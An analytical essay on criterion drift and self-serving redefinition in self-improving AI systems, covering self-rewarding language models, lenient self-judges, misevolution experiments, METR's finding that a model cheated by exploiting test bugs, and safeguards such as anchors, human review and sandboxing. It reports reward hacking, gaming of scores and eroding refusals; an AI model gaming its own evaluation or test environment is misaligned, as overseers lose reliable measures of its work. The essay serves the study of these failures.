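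In Paul's view, rules for deciding under ignorance do not help. One such rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities but still requires values for the outcomes. A prospective parent might guess a value correctly, but Paul holds that a lucky guess does not make the decision rational.

For approval rules, this means that the current criterion may provide no sound basis for judging some changes. In the table it scored the results of the proposals at 0.5 and 0.55, but Paul argues that nobody could responsibly fill in such figures for a truly new kind of outcome. A program differs from a parent because a formula or a language model will score almost anything. But a language model's score for an artefact unlike anything in its training data may be no better founded than the parent's guess.

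Asking those who have already changed doesn't help much either. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is amazing. They are judging the change by the preferences it gave them, just as the copy recommends the criterion the system installed in it. Paul doubts that even a perfect duplicate of the chooser could help by having the experience and describing it. A program can at least inspect everything its copy did and score it by the old criterion. It may therefore avoid Mary's problem of not knowing what the outcome is like, but it still has to settle whose preferences should count.

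Chang replies in *Transformative Choices* that choices like those Paul discusses, in which a later event transforms the chooser, raise no difficulties for standard approaches to rational choice. She distinguishes them from choices in which the choosing itself transforms the person. Adopting a new criterion resembles the second kind, because a program that approves the change thereby changes what it will approve next.

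Paul's argument concerns decisions based on what an outcome will be like, and she accepts that people can sometimes decide on other grounds. A diner might rationally order an unfamiliar dish as a low-stakes gamble, for example. A system could likewise gamble on a new criterion, and lower the stakes by storing the old one and restoring it after a set time. The system must not be able to cancel the restoration while using the new criterion, because a system that valued only novelty would have little reason to restore usefulness as a criterion.

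## Drift, self-serving changes and what can limit them

An approval rule applies to one change at a time, but a system may revise its criterion hundreds of times. Each change can be approved while the criterion ends up far from the original. This gradual movement is called criterion drift. A self-serving redefinition is a change to the criterion that raises the system's score without improving what it produces. Unlike drift, it requires an incentive, meaning that some part of the system rewards or selects high scores.

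### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a criterion picks the more interesting artefact from each pair. Each revision flips a random 5 per cent of these judgements. The approval rule accepts any version that agrees with its predecessor on at least 95 per cent of pairs, so every revision passes.

Let aₖ be the share of pairs on which version k agrees with the original. The next revision keeps 95 per cent of the judgements that still match the original. It also restores 5 per cent of those that don't, because a second flip brings back the first answer. So

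aₖ₊₁ = 0.95aₖ + 0.05(1 − aₖ)

and, starting from full agreement,

aₖ = (1 + 0.9ᵏ)/2

| Revisions | Agreement with the previous version | Agreement with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 67% |
| 20 | 95% | 56% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% |

Two unrelated criteria would agree on about half the pairs, so by the twentieth revision little of the original is left.

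The result depends on the flips being independent. Other patterns of flips can pass the same check at every step but lead to different levels of agreement. If the flips all fall among the same fifth of the pairs, the close calls, then a quarter of those pairs flip at each revision, the rest never change, and agreement levels off at 90 per cent. If instead every revision pushes the same way, for instance towards longer texts, and flips a fresh 5 per cent of pairs, nothing flips back. Agreement then falls to 50 per cent after ten revisions and to zero after 20, when the criterion reverses every original judgement.

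### Better products or easier marking

A self-serving redefinition looks just like an improvement in a system's own records. If the average score rises from 6 to 8 while the system revises its criterion, the records don't show whether the outputs got better or the criterion became more lenient.

| What the system scores | If the products improved | If only the criterion changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
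| Old products by the old criterion | 6 | 6 |
| New products by the old criterion | 8 | 6 |
| Old products by the new criterion | 6 | 8 |
| New products by the new criterion | 8 | 8 |

An ordinary run records only the top and bottom rows, which are identical in both cases. To fill in the middle rows, someone has to store the old criterion and the old products. (Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic would have escaped even this test, since it falsified the records and left the calculation alone.)

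### Models that learn from their own verdicts

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made a language model its own judge. They first trained Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The self-training then ran in rounds:

1. The model writes four answers to each new request.
2. The same model scores each answer out of 5, using a fixed written scale.
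3. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

| Version | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-made examples only | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
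| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

In this case, the judge's rankings moved slightly closer to human rankings, although the self-training included no new examples of judging. Its criterion changed as a side effect of learning to write better answers.

The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 picked the winners, language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and the answers more than doubled in length. The later versions also did better in a blind comparison on 50 requests, but the researchers did the rating themselves. They call their results preliminary and leave open whether the model can learn to exploit its own scoring.

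*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds explicit training for the judge and uses a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model scores each answer 11 times. It then takes on a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares these verdicts in pairs and picks the more accurate one. Training favours the winning verdicts. Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. A version without judge training reached 35.5 per cent.

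The judge also began giving higher scores. When two verdicts gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. The judge's mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. The answers it was marking all came from the model as it was before the training, so the whole rise came from the marking.

The meta-judge began with a mild preference for high scores, which training unintentionally passed on to the judge. Because the same model fills all three roles, the preference probably grew stronger in the next round. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

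Because scores cannot go above 5, they crowd together at the top as they rise, and the judge can distinguish fewer answers. A uniform rise would do no harm, since it would leave every ranking unchanged. The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose at first and then fell back.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a purer loop, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and each round of training squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100 per cent. Over three rounds, the first answer's probability rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent. This makes the model more accurate if that answer is correct, but more confident in its error if not. R-Zero carries a similar risk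 because its Solver trains on its own majority answers.

### Errors that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's verdicts can diverge from the truth. Qwen3 language models answered school mathematics problems, judged their own answers without seeing a solution, and trained on the verdicts. Zhou kept the correct answers for auditing, and neither the judge nor the training used them. In the main test, the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer in a format that left little room to work through the problems, which kept its accuracy low.

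Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, using the same training method and data, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient.

In this case the criterion hardly needed to change. Zhou froze the judge as it was before training and had it mark the later answers. It accepted 89 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 65 per cent. A stored copy of the old criterion would therefore have scored the new answers higher, as if they had improved, and only checking them against the list of correct answers could show that they hadn't.

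The possible damage depends on accuracy. Let A be the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − A)f − Am

which can never exceed 1 − A. A judge that accepts everything overstates a model with 20 per cent accuracy by 80 points, but a model with 90 per cent accuracy by only 10. When the models could write out their working and started from an accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent, Zhou found gaps of about 9 to 13 points. The headline figure, in a single-author preprint, comes from a setting designed to leave room for errors. Open-ended search also works at the edge of what a system can do, so low accuracy may be normal there.

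Judges that reason before they give a score may do better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained by non-reasoning judges learned to exploit those judges severely. Models trained by reasoning judges earned almost the highest possible reward, and their scores from a separate, stronger judge also rose. This is encouraging, but the stronger judge was another language model, and Zhou's convincing errors also fooled judges from other model families. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a list of correct answers.

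Retraining the judge alongside the model, as J-Zero does, can keep the judge reliable as the answers change. But according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the two can also settle into a state in which the model exploits the updated judge. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes such a failure in a model that learned to write code and to evaluate it with the same set of added weights. Its pass rate on the training problems rose while its score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, fell. The paper also cites a study of self-improving code agents in which the reward rose without any gain on separate tests in 73.8 per cent of runs on graphics-processor programs and 46.8 per cent of runs on algorithms.

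### Misevolution

The researchers in these experiments tracked the quality the system was supposed to improve, but a system can also lose a quality that no part of it measures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for unintended and harmful changes in a self-improving agent. They looked for it in agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

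To examine changes to the weights, one study used Absolute Zero, a system that invents its own programming tasks. The study tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps over 200 training steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, even though the self-made tasks contained nothing harmful. The reward favoured neither safer nor less safe behaviour, so this is close to pure drift, though in the models' behaviour rather than in a written criterion.

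Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent worked through programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use, while its weights stayed the same. With these strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent.

Another experiment is closer to self-serving redefinition. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept a memory of its actions and their ratings. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned from this to associate refunds with success. In effect, its goal had changed from serving the business well to pleasing the customer. Ten test requests give only a coarse measurement, but the logs support this explanation.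 A check designed for small, steady changes would be badly suited to such a sudden one.

The workflow experiment shows how a preference that seems harmless can make an agent less safe. An automatic search spent 20 iterations improving how an agent solved programming problems, and produced a workflow that makes three attempts and combines them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which is often better for a programming problem but worse for a harmful request.

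Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training after self-improvement raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

### How far a definition can move a score

Systems that rewrite their own code have also raised their scores without making the improvements the scores were meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues report that in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent achieved a perfect score on a measure of a known fault without fixing the fault.

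An evaluation from June 2026 illustrates how much can depend on the definition of success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model itself runs. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out.

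METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

METR chose these scoring rules, so this was not a case of a model redefining success in its own favor. But all three figures come from the same model and the same attempts, so a system that could edit only the line of code that defines success could have reported a huge improvement without getting better at anything.

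### A fixed anchor

The simplest protection against drift is to compare each new criterion with the original as well as with its predecessor. The system keeps an anchor, here the original judgements on a fixed set of pairs, and rejects any version that agrees with fewer than 90 per cent of them. The drifting system's first two revisions pass, with 95 and 90.5 per cent agreement, and its third fails, with 86.5 per cent. After the second revision, random changes can pass only if they flip fewer than about 0.6 per cent of judgements. A revision can also pass if it restores enough original judgements to make up for its new flips.

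A lower floor leaves more room:

| Agreement required with the original | Revisions that pass |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 70% | 8 |
| 60% | 15 |

A floor on agreement with the original criterion can also block improvements. If the original was wrong about 15 per cent of pairs, a perfect criterion would agree with it on only 85 per cent. A 90 per cent floor would reject the perfect criterion, while an 80 per cent floor would accept it but would also accept four rounds of random drift.

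The size of the anchor matters too. With only 100 pairs, a criterion whose true agreement is 86.5 per cent scores 90 per cent or more by luck nearly one time in five. If the system tries five such revisions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent. With 1,000 pairs, a single such revision passes less than one time in a thousand. Each test also reveals a little about the anchor, and a system that tests often enough can learn to satisfy it. Zhou's list of correct answers avoided this problem because it was used only to audit the results, not to choose what the system kept.

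An anchor doesn't test how a criterion evaluates artefacts unlike those the anchor contains. If every pair in it comes from early in a run, a criterion can match the original on all of them and still evaluate later discoveries in any way.

Updating the anchor can bring the drift back. Suppose the system replaces the anchor with the current criterion's judgements after every second revision. Each new anchor agrees with the last on 90.5 per cent of pairs, so every check passes, but after 20 revisions agreement with the original is 56 per cent, as before. To prevent this, the system would need a rule for deciding when a new anchor is better than the old one. If the system can revise that rule too, the criterion regress starts again.

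### Old versions, outside data and more judges

Storing every version of the criterion lets researchers fill in the middle rows of the earlier table and restore an earlier criterion. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records every change to the code, so the researchers can trace a fault and restore an earlier agent. Stored versions take up space, and scoring old products by each new criterion takes computing time. Restoring an earlier version also discards any good changes made after the bad one, unless someone can separate them. An old criterion may also have the same weaknesses as the new one, as the frozen judge in Zhou's experiment shows.

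Outside data can expose a weakness that all the versions share. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot problems, which were not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 per cent for the initial agent. The best agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the initial agent. These gains are unlikely to come from tricks that work on only one benchmark. But such a test requires a second set of problems with known answers, and it stops being an outside test once the system uses it to choose among agents. For interestingness, the closest equivalent may be the number of later discoveries, which takes a long time to measure.

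Combining several judges helps less than one might expect. Zhou used a panel of models from three families that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 43.8 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 55.2 per cent afterwards. If the judges had erred independently, the second figure would have been about 47 per cent, so their mistakes overlapped. Even independent judges would have let many wrong answers through, because each judge alone accepted more than half of them. Requiring all three to agree also meant that the panel rejected about 36 per cent of the correct answers after training.

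Changing the procedure worked much better than adding judges. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. Such a judge wrongly accepts an answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so it has to be good at solving the problems. The method also requires an answer that the judge can work out beforehand, as in mathematics. A judge of interestingness cannot write down a discovery that nobody has made yet and compare it with what the search finds.

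### Human review

As a safeguard, Lenat regularly weeded Eurisko's heuristics, which Ren and colleagues describe as pruning "heuristic drift". Present systems do more of this work themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, evaluates its modifications without human intervention, though the researchers monitor the changes.

A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and produces 80 agents, or about six a day, which is slow enough for careful review. A system that revised its criterion every minute would produce 1,440 versions a day, and people could check only a sample. Reviewers also need to compare each revision with more than the previous version. With only that comparison, they would see 95 per cent agreement every time and have no reason to object.

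Human reviewers can be mistaken in the same way as automatic judges. Zhou cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead human evaluators. People's standards may also shift over a long run. It may not be possible to tell from the records whether a reviewer has learned to appreciate a new kind of product or has just got used to it.

Zhang and colleagues leave open how people should stay involved. Designers could make human approval part of what the system optimises, or train a model to imitate human preferences, but both options raise problems of scale and reliability. They also suggest exploring a part of the system that cannot be modified and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This part could stop a harmful run even if nobody was watching, but its criterion would be fixed and would keep its designers' blind spots.

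### Control against creativity

Each of these safeguards limits what a system can become. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described this in 2020 as a tension between control and creativity, and researchers still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

The case for control is that designers cannot test in advance for every harm an unforeseen product might cause. Shao and colleagues cite Sheth and colleagues (2025) on how unpredictability and misalignment arise in open-ended AI. Zhang and colleagues, who also cite that work, warn that repeated self-modification could make a program's logic too complex for people to understand and oversee. The misevolution experiments give these worries some support, since safety declined in systems that were optimized only for task performance.

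A rule strict enough to exclude every bad change would also exclude many good ones. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended the line that led to it. The same may hold for criteria, because a new standard of interestingness can look worse at first, both by the old standard and by its early results. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that kept only the latest working agent, and so could not return to earlier ones, also did worse than the full system, which suggests that storing old versions can help with creativity as well as control.

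The two sides disagree less if the limits apply to what a system can do instead of what it may find interesting. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, which did not rule out any idea about how to write a better agent. This works as long as the products stay inside the environment. But a design, a proof or a tool is useful only once somebody takes it out, and then someone has to judge whether it is safe. That judgement still needs a criterion, but it applies only to the products taken out, which may be far fewer than the revisions that led to them.
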